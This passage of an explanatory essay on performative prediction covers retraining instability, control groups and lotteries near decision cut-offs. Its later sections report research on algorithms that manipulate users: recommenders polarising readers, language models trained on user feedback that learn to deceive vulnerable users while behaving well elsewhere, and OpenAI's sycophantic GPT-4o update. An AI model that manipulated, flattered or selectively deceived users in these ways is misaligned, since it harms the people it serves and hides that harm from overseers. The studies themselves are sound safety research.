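Minimising prediction error would also leave students without the help they need. With the cut-off in place, the performatively optimal prediction is exactly 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. At that prediction nobody gets help, and 60 per cent miss the date. A college that never retrained its first model would keep predicting 0.6 and help everyone every year. Its squared error would be higher, at 0.30, but only 30 per cent would miss the date.

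When help is given in proportion to predicted risk, the stable prediction (0.462) is close to the optimal one (0.469). Perdomo and colleagues prove that this gap is always small when the reaction is weak and the loss is strongly convex. For this example, their upper limit on the gap is 0.3, much larger than the actual gap of about 0.007.

### Bias from replacing a model

The first model's prediction of 0.6 was never wrong about what would happen without help. The retrained model answers a different question, as Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. If ρ₀ is the first score, fitted before anybody acted on a score, and ρ₁ is the second, then

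ρ₀ estimates E[Y | X]

ρ₁ estimates E[Y | X, when staff act on ρ₀]

In "naive" replacement, an institution fits a new score, ρ₁, to the latest records and replaces ρ₀ with it. ρ₁ is fitted on the assumption that staff are still responding to ρ₀, but they no longer see it. The estimate would also be wrong if the institution withdrew both scores.

One example is a score for the risk of emergency admission to hospital. The first version correctly identifies a drug that raises the risk, so doctors take high-risk patients off it, and fewer of them are admitted. The second version is trained on the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, so it underestimates the drug's danger. Doctors who rely on it may leave the next patients on the drug.

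Liley and colleagues also work out what happens after the model is replaced many times. They write h(z) for the risk that results when the current score is z. Higher scores bring more help, so h slopes downwards, and exactly one score equals the risk it produces. If the slope at that score is −1 or steeper, the scores never reach it unless they start there, and they tend towards alternating between two values. The scores settle if interventions change little enough with the score and risk changes little enough with the interventions. The rule that settled at 0.46 has a slope of −0.3, and the rule with the narrow band has a slope of −1.5. The theorem assumes that help changes smoothly with the score, so it does not cover the cut-off.

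In one of Liley and colleagues' invented examples, the scores settled for patients with some combinations of characteristics and oscillated for others. A hospital that looked only at the average score could miss the oscillation. The calculations assume perfect estimates and a fresh group of patients each time, so the oscillation does not come from noisy data. Liley and colleagues also show that a better fitting method can produce a model that performs worse in use, which might lead a hospital to reject a real improvement.

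Even when the scores settle, the result may be poor. Liley and colleagues give an example in which the stable score fails to achieve what they take to be the real aim, preventing as many bad outcomes as possible with limited resources. In the college example, a prediction of 0.46 is accurate as long as 46 per cent of students get help. If a new manager thought these students were at only moderate risk and ended the help, 60 per cent would miss the date.

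The theory of performative risk does not capture this danger. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that Perdomo and colleagues compare deployed models with one another and leave out the case where the institution uses no model. Their framework therefore cannot measure the good or harm of using a model at all. The paper also describes a retraining method that keeps estimating what would happen without the model. In the college example, this method would return 0.6 each time, a stable prediction but one that would not minimise performative risk.

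### Applicants who respond perfectly

Jumps can come from the people the model scores as well as from the institution's rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues worked out what retraining does when people respond perfectly to a rule, moving exactly to the decision cut-off or not at all.

The proof uses a simple setting. Each person has one characteristic, x, and a true label of 1 or 0, such as whether they would repay a loan. The chance that the label is 1 rises with x and passes one half somewhere inside the range of x. The decision-maker accepts everyone at or above a cut-off and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. People can change x, but this does not change their label. A cut-off is locally stable if no small adjustment to it would reduce mistakes on the data that results when people respond to that cut-off.

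Locally stable cut-offs exist if everyone responds perfectly or if no one responds. If some people never respond and the rest respond perfectly, there is no locally stable cut-off, however small either group is, and retraining oscillates.

Suppose a lender's applicants have credit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each applicant's original score is also her percentage chance of repaying. If applicants don't react to the cut-off, the best cut-off is 50. Now suppose that anyone up to 20 points below the cut-off will raise her score to meet it.

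If every applicant does this, a cut-off of 60 is stable. The applicants who started between 40 and 60 are now all at 60, and half of them will repay, so the lender gains nothing by excluding them. Lowering the cut-off slightly would admit nobody new, because no one is left just below it.

Now suppose that one applicant in ten never responds. Retraining then goes through a cycle:

1. With the cut-off at 60, the only applicants still between 40 and 60 are those who never respond. Most of those above 50 would repay, so the lender lowers the cut-off to 50.
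2. Applicants who started between 30 and 50 raise their scores to 50. Only 40 per cent of them will repay, so the lender moves the cut-off just above 50 to exclude them.
3. At the next round, applicants move up to the new cut-off, and the lender raises it slightly again.
4. At about 59.7, the lender gains more by accepting the unresponsive applicants above 50 than by excluding the crowd at the line. The cut-off drops back to 50.

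The size of the cycle depends surprisingly little on the share of applicants who never respond. The cut-off climbs to almost 60 if they are 1 per cent of applicants, to 58.3 if they are half, and to 54.8 if they are 90 per cent.

Jagadeesan and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 100,000 people. Half were labelled 1 and half 0, and each group's scores were centred on its label, with some overlap between the groups. With retraining, the cut-off settled when everyone responded perfectly, but it swung widely when even a very small share of people never responded. They take this reversal as a reason to distrust the assumption of perfect responses.

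### Noisy responses

Observed behaviour gives another reason for distrust. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to credit scores and Yelp ratings, which lack the predicted jumps, and to a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, who built an app that imitated digital lending. Participants earned a reward if the app classified them as having a high income. Those who saw the formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see it often failed to move in the right direction.

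Under the noisy-response model, one applicant might think the lender's cut-off of 60 is 57 and fall short, while another thinks it is 64 and overshoots. Because these errors vary, a small change in the cut-off changes the pattern of scores only slightly. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a locally stable cut-off exists whenever the combined response is smooth in this way, even if some people never respond. In their simulation, noise greatly reduced the swings caused by adding people who never respond.

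Halving the typical misjudgement doubles the theoretical limit on how fast the population's response can change. With very little of this noise, people behave almost like perfect responders. Retraining may also never find a stable cut-off even when one exists, as with the narrow band in the college example.

Thresholds can therefore cause instability, but the remedy and the people affected depend on the case. Noise in applicants' responses steadies the lender's cut-off because the instability came from applicants clustering at it. Noise would not help the college, whose own rule switches help on or off for every student with the same score. If students' risks varied, help would alternate from year to year only for those whose risk is above 0.5 without it and below 0.5 with it. A student whose risk falls from 0.9 to 0.6 with help would get it every year, and one whose risk is 0.4 without help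 would never get it.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* contrasts self-negating predictions, where a warning brings help that prevents the outcome, with self-fulfilling ones. One of its examples is a model that predicts whether a patient will die, and so may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Suppose a group of patients has a 40 per cent risk of death with full treatment and 90 per cent without it, and doctors withdraw treatment when the predicted risk is above 0.5. A model that predicts 0.4 is stable, because doctors continue treatment and 40 per cent of the patients die. But if the first model mistakenly predicts 0.55, doctors withdraw treatment, 90 per cent die, and the retrained model predicts 0.9. That model is also stable, because its prediction matches the death rate without treatment. The cut-off causes no oscillation here, but it turns a small prediction error into a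 permanent rise in deaths.

Perdomo, Liley, Jagadeesan and their colleagues demonstrated these oscillations with proofs and simulations, not with records from a real college or bank. Their results establish that retraining can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

### Memory and outside change

In the original theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the population always reacts to a model as if it were the first one anybody had used. The same model must therefore produce the same data in its tenth year as in its first. That cannot be true of students who have grown tired of a college's texts, or of households that keep saving electricity after their energy reports stop. Some later work lets the data depend on earlier models too, but still assumes that the history of the models determines every change in the data.

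*Partially Performative Prediction* adds change from outside. In round t, the data follow

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) × D(θ) + αₜ × Pₜ

D(θ) is the response to the model, Pₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect, and αₜ is the share of the data that comes from Pₜ. If α is the smallest such share in any round, the convergence condition becomes

ε < γ ÷ [(1 − α) × β]

This condition is easier to meet than the original one, because only part of the data reacts to the model. Suppose the college uses the steep rule from the table, with a sensitivity of 1.5, but half of each year's records come from a partner college that never offers help. The effective sensitivity is then 0.75, and the predictions settle at 0.51 instead of alternating between 0.6 and 0.3.

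The model's prediction is stable but inaccurate for both groups of students. The college's own students, some of whom get help, miss the date 43 per cent of the time, and the partner's students miss it 60 per cent of the time. The model's single figure of 0.51 is the average of the two. *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports a related concern that repeated retraining may rely more and more on the majority and represent smaller groups poorly.

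Outside change also moves the stable model. If the risk at the partner college rises to 0.7, the stable prediction rises from 0.51 to 0.54. If that risk changes every year, so does the stable model, and the college has only last year's data to find it. *Partially Performative Prediction* measures the resulting loss by adding up how much worse the model performs in each round than that round's stable model. For full retraining, the total is at most a constant multiple of the sum of two distances: the gap between the first model and the first stable model, and the length of the path the stable model then follows. Retraining therefore works well when outside change is slow but can work badly when it is fast, even if people react only weakly to the model.

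The paper tests this in a simulation based on credit records of 30,000 people. Some simulated borrowers changed whatever characteristics they could to improve their scores, while an outside group ignored the model. When the outside group's average characteristics stayed the same, retraining did better the longer the group remained a large part of the data. When those averages changed at random every round, retraining did better the faster the group's share shrank.

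In this simulation, a formula determined how borrowers responded, and the researchers set in advance what share of the change came from outside causes. A college does not know that share, and the right response depends on it. Retraining more often can help the college keep up with gradual outside change, but if its own cut-off is causing the swings, more frequent retraining only makes them come faster.

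## When a model gains by changing the person

An organisation can reduce a model's error by retraining it to fit people's behaviour more closely. If the organisation controls what people see, it can also reduce the error by changing their behaviour to fit the model. The imaginary school's "optimal" model reduced its error in the second way.

Any model scored on people's future behaviour can potentially raise its score by changing the people. A model scored on accuracy does better if people become more predictable, and a news feed scored on clicks does better if readers come to like whatever is easiest to supply. An algorithm that tries many actions and keeps the ones that raise its score may produce these changes by trial and error, without anyone intending them.

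### Predictions that come true

Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, analyse a platform that sells predictions about its users to other businesses. In their main example, which is fictitious, a ride-sharing or social media company wants to sell drivers' risk scores to an insurer. It measures risk by how much a driver uses its app at the wheel. To win the contract, it takes four steps:

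1. It fits a model to past records.
2. It predicts app use a week ahead for a sample of drivers and gives the predictions to the insurer.
3. During the week, it sends each driver more or fewer notifications, so that actual use moves towards the prediction.
4. At the end of the week, the insurer compares the predictions with what the drivers did.

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, could carry out the third step automatically. Engineers would only have to reward the software for keeping its prediction error small, and they might do so without thinking about the consequences.

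For people with given characteristics, the expected squared error of an ordinary prediction has three parts:

error without intervention = σ² + bias² + variance

The noise, σ², measures how much people with the same characteristics differ. The bias is their true average behaviour minus the model's average prediction, and the variance measures how much the prediction would change from one training sample to another. If the platform intervenes after making its prediction, the error becomes

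error with intervention = σ̃² + (τ + bias)² + variance

Here τ is the intervention's average treatment effect on these people, and σ̃² is the remaining noise. To derive this result, Shmueli and Tafti split each error into three parts: the distance from a person's behaviour to the new group average, from that average to the model's average prediction, and from the average prediction to the actual prediction. They then square the sum, and the cross terms average to zero.

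Suppose some drivers would use the app 10 times a day while driving, with a standard deviation of 3, and the model predicts 14 on average, giving a bias of −4. With a variance of 1, the errors are as follows.

| Effect of the notifications | Noise | (τ + bias)² | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 16 | 1 | 26 |
| Raise use by 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Raise use by 4 and make drivers more alike | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
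| Raise use by 8 | 9 | 16 | 1 | 26 |

In the third row, the model is unchanged and its error has fallen by four-fifths, but the drivers have become more dangerous. Shifting the drivers' average toward the model's prediction lowers the error as long as the shift is less than twice the bias. If the model has no bias, shifting the average can only raise the error, and the platform gains only by making people more alike.

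The formula holds if the size of the push stays the same whatever the model predicts. A platform that steers each driver towards the prediction it made for them could do better than the formula implies, because behaviour would then move towards the prediction even when it was wrong. With perfect control over behaviour, the error would be zero, however unstable the model. Shmueli and Tafti's suggestion that the strategy gains little when the variance is high is therefore too reassuring. Their derivation covers only continuous outcomes, such as minutes of app use, and they leave yes-or-no outcomes for later work.

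The platform's interests can oppose its customer's. Shmueli and Tafti mention a stress-reduction app whose maker buys predictions of users' mental health risk in order to help those at high risk. Suppose the platform predicts a stress score of 70 for somebody who would score 60 without any intervention. If the app brings her down to 40, the prediction is off by 30 points. But the platform can make its prediction exactly right by showing her distressing posts until she reaches 70. As in the college example, accuracy after the intervention is the wrong thing to reward.

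A customer would find the manipulation hard to detect. An ordinary randomised test splits the affected users evenly between its two arms, so comparing the arms would not reveal it. The insurer might notice only after buying scores for drivers the platform had not steered and finding those scores less accurate. Shmueli and Tafti offer no evidence that any company has done this. Their decomposition shows how much a platform could gain if it had enough influence over its users.

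### Hidden incentives

The insurer's supplier is explicitly rewarded for changing behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ask when an algorithm will change behaviour without such a reward. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean distribution shift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. It can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and prevents the crashes it predicts.

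Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would raise the algorithm's score. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, for instance because training rewards only the immediate result. They built two very simple tests of whether an incentive stays hidden.

In the first example, an algorithm repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the variation in the other in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. If the other number has a variance of 1, it reduces the expected squared error in the next round by 1.

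The second test is a game in which the algorithm plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. An algorithm trained only on the current round's reward should defect every time. Krueger and colleagues count persistent cooperation as a failure because it means the algorithm is influencing its own future conditions.

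Ordinary training methods other than Q-learning passed both tests. Large populations often failed under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that had made its own environment easier scored well at selection time, so its behaviour spread. Q-learning failed the second test in three of five runs even without selection among learners, cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so cooperating tended to coincide with the higher rewards that earlier cooperation had produced.

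Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and that people who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove away some types of reader sooner. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Among learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, those that had population-based training caused more change than equally accurate learners that had not.

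The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it makes. This largely worked in the two tests but not in the news simulation. No theorem supports the findings, and the simulated readers changed because the researchers had programmed them to. The experiments do show that rewarding only immediate results doesn't always remove the long-term incentive. A company could also reintroduce that incentive itself by testing many versions of a short-sighted recommender and keeping whichever has the best figures after a month.

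### User tampering

Most commercial interest is in recommenders designed to optimise for long-term results. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study cases where such a system raises long-term engagement by manipulating a user's opinions. In their causal diagram, the path the designers intended runs from a recommendation to the user's recorded clicks to the reward. Another path runs from the recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, then to the reward.

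They separate two claims about the second path:

- Tampering is *learnable* if the system can influence the user's opinions and doing so would raise its expected reward.
- A system *exploits* tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions.

The diagram can show only that the path exists. Whether a real system exploits it depends on how people respond and on what the system learns in training. Most remedies for "reward tampering", where a system interferes with its own scoring rule, do not carry over to this problem, because here the rule stays the same (one point per click, for example) and the user changes.

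To test the second claim, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system on five simulated users. For each of 30 recommendations per user, it chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking each of the others. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan and so more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75 per cent chance.

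The trained system usually spent the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It kept to centrist articles for the centrist user, whose opinions it couldn't usefully move. The same three stages appeared with four users who were not part of its training.

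A simple calculation shows why this increases clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average from the strong-left user if his opinions stayed the same. If seven right-wing articles were enough to raise his chance of clicking left-wing ones to 75 per cent, showing him those seven and then 23 left-wing articles would bring about 18 clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had the most clicks per article. It earned a similar total reward, which they take to suggest that a system could do well without tampering. But random recommendations include some from the opposing side, so the crude rule also polarised users to some extent. The comparison therefore can't show how much reward a system would lose by leaving opinions alone.

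The assumption about polarisation matters most. It draws on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made some people more partisan, but Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their version as greatly simplified. If such articles made people more moderate instead, this strategy would stop working, and the system might find another or have nothing to exploit.

### Shifting preferences in a recommender

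A platform would ideally detect such effects before releasing a new recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on past choices to infer what each user currently prefers and how those preferences change with what the user sees. They can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender before it is deployed.

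Testing the method requires knowing people's real preferences, which no data set contains, so Carroll and colleagues used simulated users. Each simulated user gradually adopts preferences that the feed seems likely to satisfy, an assumption taken from an economic theory of chosen preferences. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably than others, which creates an incentive for a recommender to push users towards those tastes. The recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards them, concentrating users in a narrow range of tastes. One trained only for immediate engagement had the same effect, but more weakly.

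Carroll and colleagues then scored the items that users chose by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The random feed stands in for having no recommender. They also trained a penalised version that counted all three scores equally.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
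|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the best of the three on the usual engagement measure, but it was worthless by the standards its users held at the start. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent and removed most of the shift.

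In practice, a company would have to train and evaluate its recommender with an estimated model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised version still ranked first. But with the estimated model, the unpenalised recommender, which most needed scrutiny, had a combined score of 7.17, more than twice its true score of 3.36.

These results show that the method can work in a simulation that meets the method's assumptions. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a model would gain from manipulation, and they acknowledge that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways, for instance through beliefs about the world. The method also requires a formula that links preferences to choices. If the formula is wrong, the company could mistake a habit for a preference.

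### Reward functions that can change

Carroll and other researchers later put the problem in more general terms in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a fixed reward function. The paper adds a set of possible reward functions, which differ in a parameter θ that represents what the person currently values. Two expressions define what is new:

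T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

R_θ(s, a, s′)

The transition function gives the probability that action a turns state s and values θ into state s′ and values θ′, so an action can change both the world and the person. The reward function gives the value of that step to someone with values θ. People with different values, or one person at different times, can judge the same step differently.

Suppose a reader values an hour of long articles at 8 and an hour of short videos at 4. After a month of videos, she values articles at 3 and videos at 9. If a feed is scored by her values at the time, it can get 8 an hour by leaving her as she is, or eventually 9 an hour by changing her. Over a long enough period, the total score is higher if the feed changes her, even though the videos are worth only 4 an hour by her original values.

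The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence of this kind. Its definition provides a way to describe the problem but doesn't address how easily real people's values change.

### Training on users' feedback

Chatbots can have the same problem, because a company can train them on ratings from the people they talk to. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk she gave while working on safety at Google DeepMind, describes some hypothetical cases. A user asks for a table at a restaurant that is full. The chatbot persuades him that he would prefer to eat somewhere else instead of telling him the restaurant is full, and he gives it a thumbs-up. Another user wants to overcome an addiction, but in the moment she rates a reply that feeds it above one that tells her to stop.

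Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. Some users were vulnerable, meaning manipulative or deceptive replies could win their approval, and the models reliably learned to give such replies. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everybody else.

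That pattern would be hard to detect from an average. If a model mistreats only the 2 users in 100 who are vulnerable, a random check of 20 conversations has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. Williams and colleagues also tried extra safety training and using another language model to filter out bad replies. Both helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the researchers decided in advance how the vulnerable users would rate such replies, the experiment shows what happens when a model is trained on exploitable feedback but doesn't measure how common that feedback is.

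In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

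The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The episode is good evidence that real users can approve of behaviour that is against their interests. It is weaker evidence for the theory of shifting preferences, because a chatbot can flatter people who already enjoy flattery without changing what they want. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so its account cannot show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

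### Which changes are legitimate?

A simple rule against changing what people want would forbid much that they value. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that schools try to instil fairness and self-control, and that therapists and public health campaigns try to weaken the desire for drugs or cigarettes. They also review evidence that preferences are less settled than the rule assumes. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Their wants also change with age, hunger and past choices, and even asking about a preference can alter it.

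Judging a change by the person's earlier preferences prevents the system from tampering with the standard. The main objection is that this counts every change as a loss, including growing up. Carroll and colleagues call the proposal very crude and don't want a recommender that tries to keep its users the same. Using the person's earlier goals as the standard, instead of her earlier urges, partly answers the objection. Kanwal and Tran distinguish between immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and broad values. A smoker who installs an app to help him quit has asked it to change his desire to smoke for the sake of his goal of quitting. But the objection still applies to a pupil who discovers a love of music at school, because she had no earlier musical goal for her teacher to serve.

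Judging by later preferences counts the pupil's music lessons as a benefit, since she is glad of them afterwards, but it can also justify almost any change. In the example of the reader, her old values favour the articles and her new values favour the videos. The arithmetic would be the same if a music course had moved her from pop songs to string quartets, although many people would judge that case differently. The difference must lie in how the change came about, which the ratings don't measure.

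One proposed standard is considered endorsement, under which a change is acceptable if the person would approve of it after reflecting with good information about how it happened. The pupil would probably approve of her lessons, and the left-wing user would probably object to a plan to make him angrier so that he clicked more. Kanwal and Tran include reflective endorsement among several requirements, along with sound beliefs, limits on manipulation and protection of people's ability to direct their own lives. But people reflect with the same mind that the system has been influencing. A person who has spent a year with a persuasive chatbot may sincerely endorse what it taught her. An algorithm also needs an estimate of what she would say on reflection, and if answers depend on the question's wording, a designer can obtain the endorsement by choosing that wording.

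The remaining approach makes no judgement about preferences and tries to ensure that the system gets no reward for changing them. Krueger and colleagues stress that this differs from rewarding a system for keeping preferences fixed, because it leaves people free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. However, a system can still influence people without an incentive to do so. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender trained only for immediate engagement also moved people away from their initial tastes. Removing the incentive is also hard, as the failure of context swapping in the news simulation showed.

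A behaviour-change model will always have some incentive to change people, because its purpose is to change what they do. Students who are anxious about money may file their forms sooner, so a college that rewards its model for getting forms filed may also reward it for making students more anxious. The college can avoid this only if it can tell the two effects apart.

The penalised recommender is a compromise between these views, because it counts present preferences, initial preferences and those that might have developed without it. The weights are open to dispute, but they mattered little in that simulation. The penalised version beat the unpenalised long-term one as long as initial and random-feed preferences each counted for at least a fifth as much as present ones. People who disagree about which preferences should count most could therefore still have agreed to avoid the unpenalised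 one.

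## Methods that keep a behaviour-change model accurate in use

Shrinkage and fresh hold-out samples can reduce selection error before launch. Bandit algorithms that model habituation can account for one kind of shift in people's responses. Many other errors appear only after launch, when the organisation may have stopped collecting the data needed to detect them.

### A standing control group

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to keep randomising after launch. The college would do the following each year:

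1. Before anybody acts on the scores, it draws lots to place a small share of students in a control group.
2. It sends these students no texts, whatever the model recommends.
3. In July, among the students the model selected, it compares the filing rates of those in the control group and those who got texts.
4. It refits its estimates of baseline risk to the control group alone, and its estimates of treatment effects to both groups.

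Liley and colleagues compare a randomly chosen control group of this kind to a clinical trial that continues through every update of the model. The group would also stop the college's predictions from alternating between 0.6 and 0.3. Nobody in it gets help, so a model fitted to its members' records predicts 0.6 each time.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) stresses that an institution has to create a control group deliberately. People who received a score but no help can't serve as the control group, because their scores were often the reason they got no help. Even a deliberate control group can't show whether texts would work on students the model rejects, because those students get no texts in either group. The college can learn that only by texting a few of them at random.

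The main statistical cost is the number of people required. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual formula is

people in each arm ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the rates without and with the intervention. The figure of 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If 40 per cent of students file unprompted and texts raise this to 43 per cent, the college needs about 4,200 students in each arm. If it holds back only one student in ten, it needs about 2,300 in the control group and 21,000 who get texts. Holding back 2,300 students would cost about 70 on-time filings.

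The college will therefore be late to detect drift in small groups. If 400 evening students enter each arm every year, it needs more than ten years to collect 4,200 in each, and by then the effect may have changed again. With one year's 400 in each arm, it could reliably detect only an effect of about 10 points or more. A change in an effect is harder to detect than the effect itself. To detect that texts which added 6 points last year add only 3 this year, the college would need about 8,500 students in each arm in both years.

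The college must also choose between keeping the same control group and drawing a new one each year. A permanent group shows what the whole programme has achieved, including any habits it has formed, but the same students go without help every year. Drawing a new group avoids this, but some of its members will have received texts in earlier years, so the comparison shows only what this year's texts add.

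### Withholding help

A larger control group makes the model more accurate for everyone else but leaves more people without its benefits. For a population of N people with n in the control group, the expected number of bad outcomes is

n × a + (N − n) × b(n)

Here a is the risk of a bad outcome for somebody whose care is not guided by a score, and b(n) is the risk when care is guided by a score fitted to a control group of n people. In an invented example, a is 0.5, b(n) is 0.4 + 20 ÷ n, and the population is 10,000. A score fitted to a control group of 200 does not reduce the risk, so 5,000 people have bad outcomes. The best size for the control group is about 1,400, which results in 4,263 bad outcomes, compared with 4,520 for a control group of 5,000. If the population doubles, the best size rises to 2,000, so the share of people in the control group falls from 14 to 10 per cent.

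*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* concedes that using a control group looks ethically doubtful, but argues that it confines the harm of poor predictions to the group's own members, whereas the alternatives make the score inaccurate for the whole population. According to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), the more dangerous it is for a patient to have no score, the more dangerous an inaccurate score usually is. Whether a control group is necessary depends on how far the population drifts and how strongly the model affects its own data.

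That argument justifies the practice for patients as a whole, but it doesn't give any particular patient a reason to accept a worse chance. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a score fitted to them could mislead doctors about everyone else. An institution could balance the volunteers on characteristics such as age and sex, but not on differences it hasn't recorded. Skipping consent could damage trust in the health system.

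The objection is weaker where there is not enough help for everyone. A college with 1,000 appointments for 5,000 students will turn away 4,000 of them in any case. Suppose it randomly picks 100 of the top 1,000 students on its list as a control group and gives their appointments to the next 100 students. If an appointment would raise the chance of filing by 10 percentage points for the control group and 7 for the next 100, the control group loses about 10 filings and the other students gain about 7, so the college loses only about 3 overall.

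### Graded outcomes

The proxy error caused by an outcome cut-off is simple to fix where the original measurement exists. The organisation records that measurement rather than whether it passed the cut-off, compares the averages with and without the intervention, and trains its model on the difference.

This also means the control group can be smaller. In the earlier fitness app example, reminders added 1,000 steps a day for people averaging 8,000 and 2,000 for people averaging 4,000. The table shows roughly how many people each arm needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting these effects.

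| Group | Counting who reaches 10,000 steps | Comparing average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging 8,000 steps | 120 | 63 |
| Averaging 4,000 steps | 400 | 16 |

The saving is largest for the people furthest from the target, whose progress the pass mark conceals.

Comparing averages on a graded scale treats 1,000 extra steps as equally valuable to somebody who walks 2,000 a day and somebody who walks 12,000, unless the analyst gives them different weights. A graded scale also doesn't stop people from shaking their phones to add steps. Sometimes the cut-off has real consequences. Students needed 65 on a Regents exam for the standard diploma, so a school could report the share who reached 65 alongside the average score. The studies of schools in Chicago and New York give good reason to distrust pass marks, but they did not test whether a model trained on a graded scale would do better.

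### Lotteries near the decision cut-off

A decision cut-off can make retraining oscillate, and it leaves no comparison group because everybody with the same score gets the same treatment. A lottery confined to a band of scores around the cut-off can help with both problems. Students above the band all get help, those below it get none, and within it the chance of help rises steadily with the score. An analyst can then compare students in the band who got help with those who didn't, giving more weight to those whose lottery result was less likely. For example, a student who had a one-in-four chance of getting help and got it would count as four students.

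The lottery does little harm, because it mostly affects people for whom the model's ranking is least decisive. However, it measures the effect of help only for those people. The band must also be wide enough for retraining to settle. In the college example, where help cuts the risk of missing the date by 0.3, the band must cover more than 0.3 of the risk scale. If the college were large, a band of 0.05 might be enough to estimate the effect of help near the cut-off, but the predictions would still swing from year to year.

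The college could instead vary the amount of help, for instance by giving longer appointments to students with higher scores. If the benefit grew in proportion to the time, this would keep retraining as stable as a lottery does, and no student inside the band would depend on luck. But students with the same score would again get the same help, so the college could not separate the effect of the appointment from the effect of being at higher risk.

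### Estimating effects from a moving cut-off

Some institutions can't randomise but do change their cut-off over time. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate a treatment effect from those changes. The method builds on the regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that only one got the intervention.

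The usual design assumes a fixed model and cut-off. Suppose a clinic treats patients whose predicted risk exceeds 10 per cent, and later raises the line to 15 per cent. A patient at 12 per cent gets treatment early in the study, while a similar patient goes without it later. That gives a useful extra comparison, but it also creates a difficulty. The results of earlier patients helped to set the new line, so their outcomes influenced who got treatment afterwards. The method deals with this as follows:

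1. The clinic keeps every version of its model and cut-off.
2. For each patient, an analyst calculates the score that each version would have given, measured from that version's cut-off. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues call these scores counterfactual risks.
3. The analyst condenses them into a few summary numbers, since most versions give similar scores, and models how outcomes depend on them with and without treatment.
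4. The analyst predicts both outcomes for each patient and averages the difference over those whose score under the latest version is close to r.

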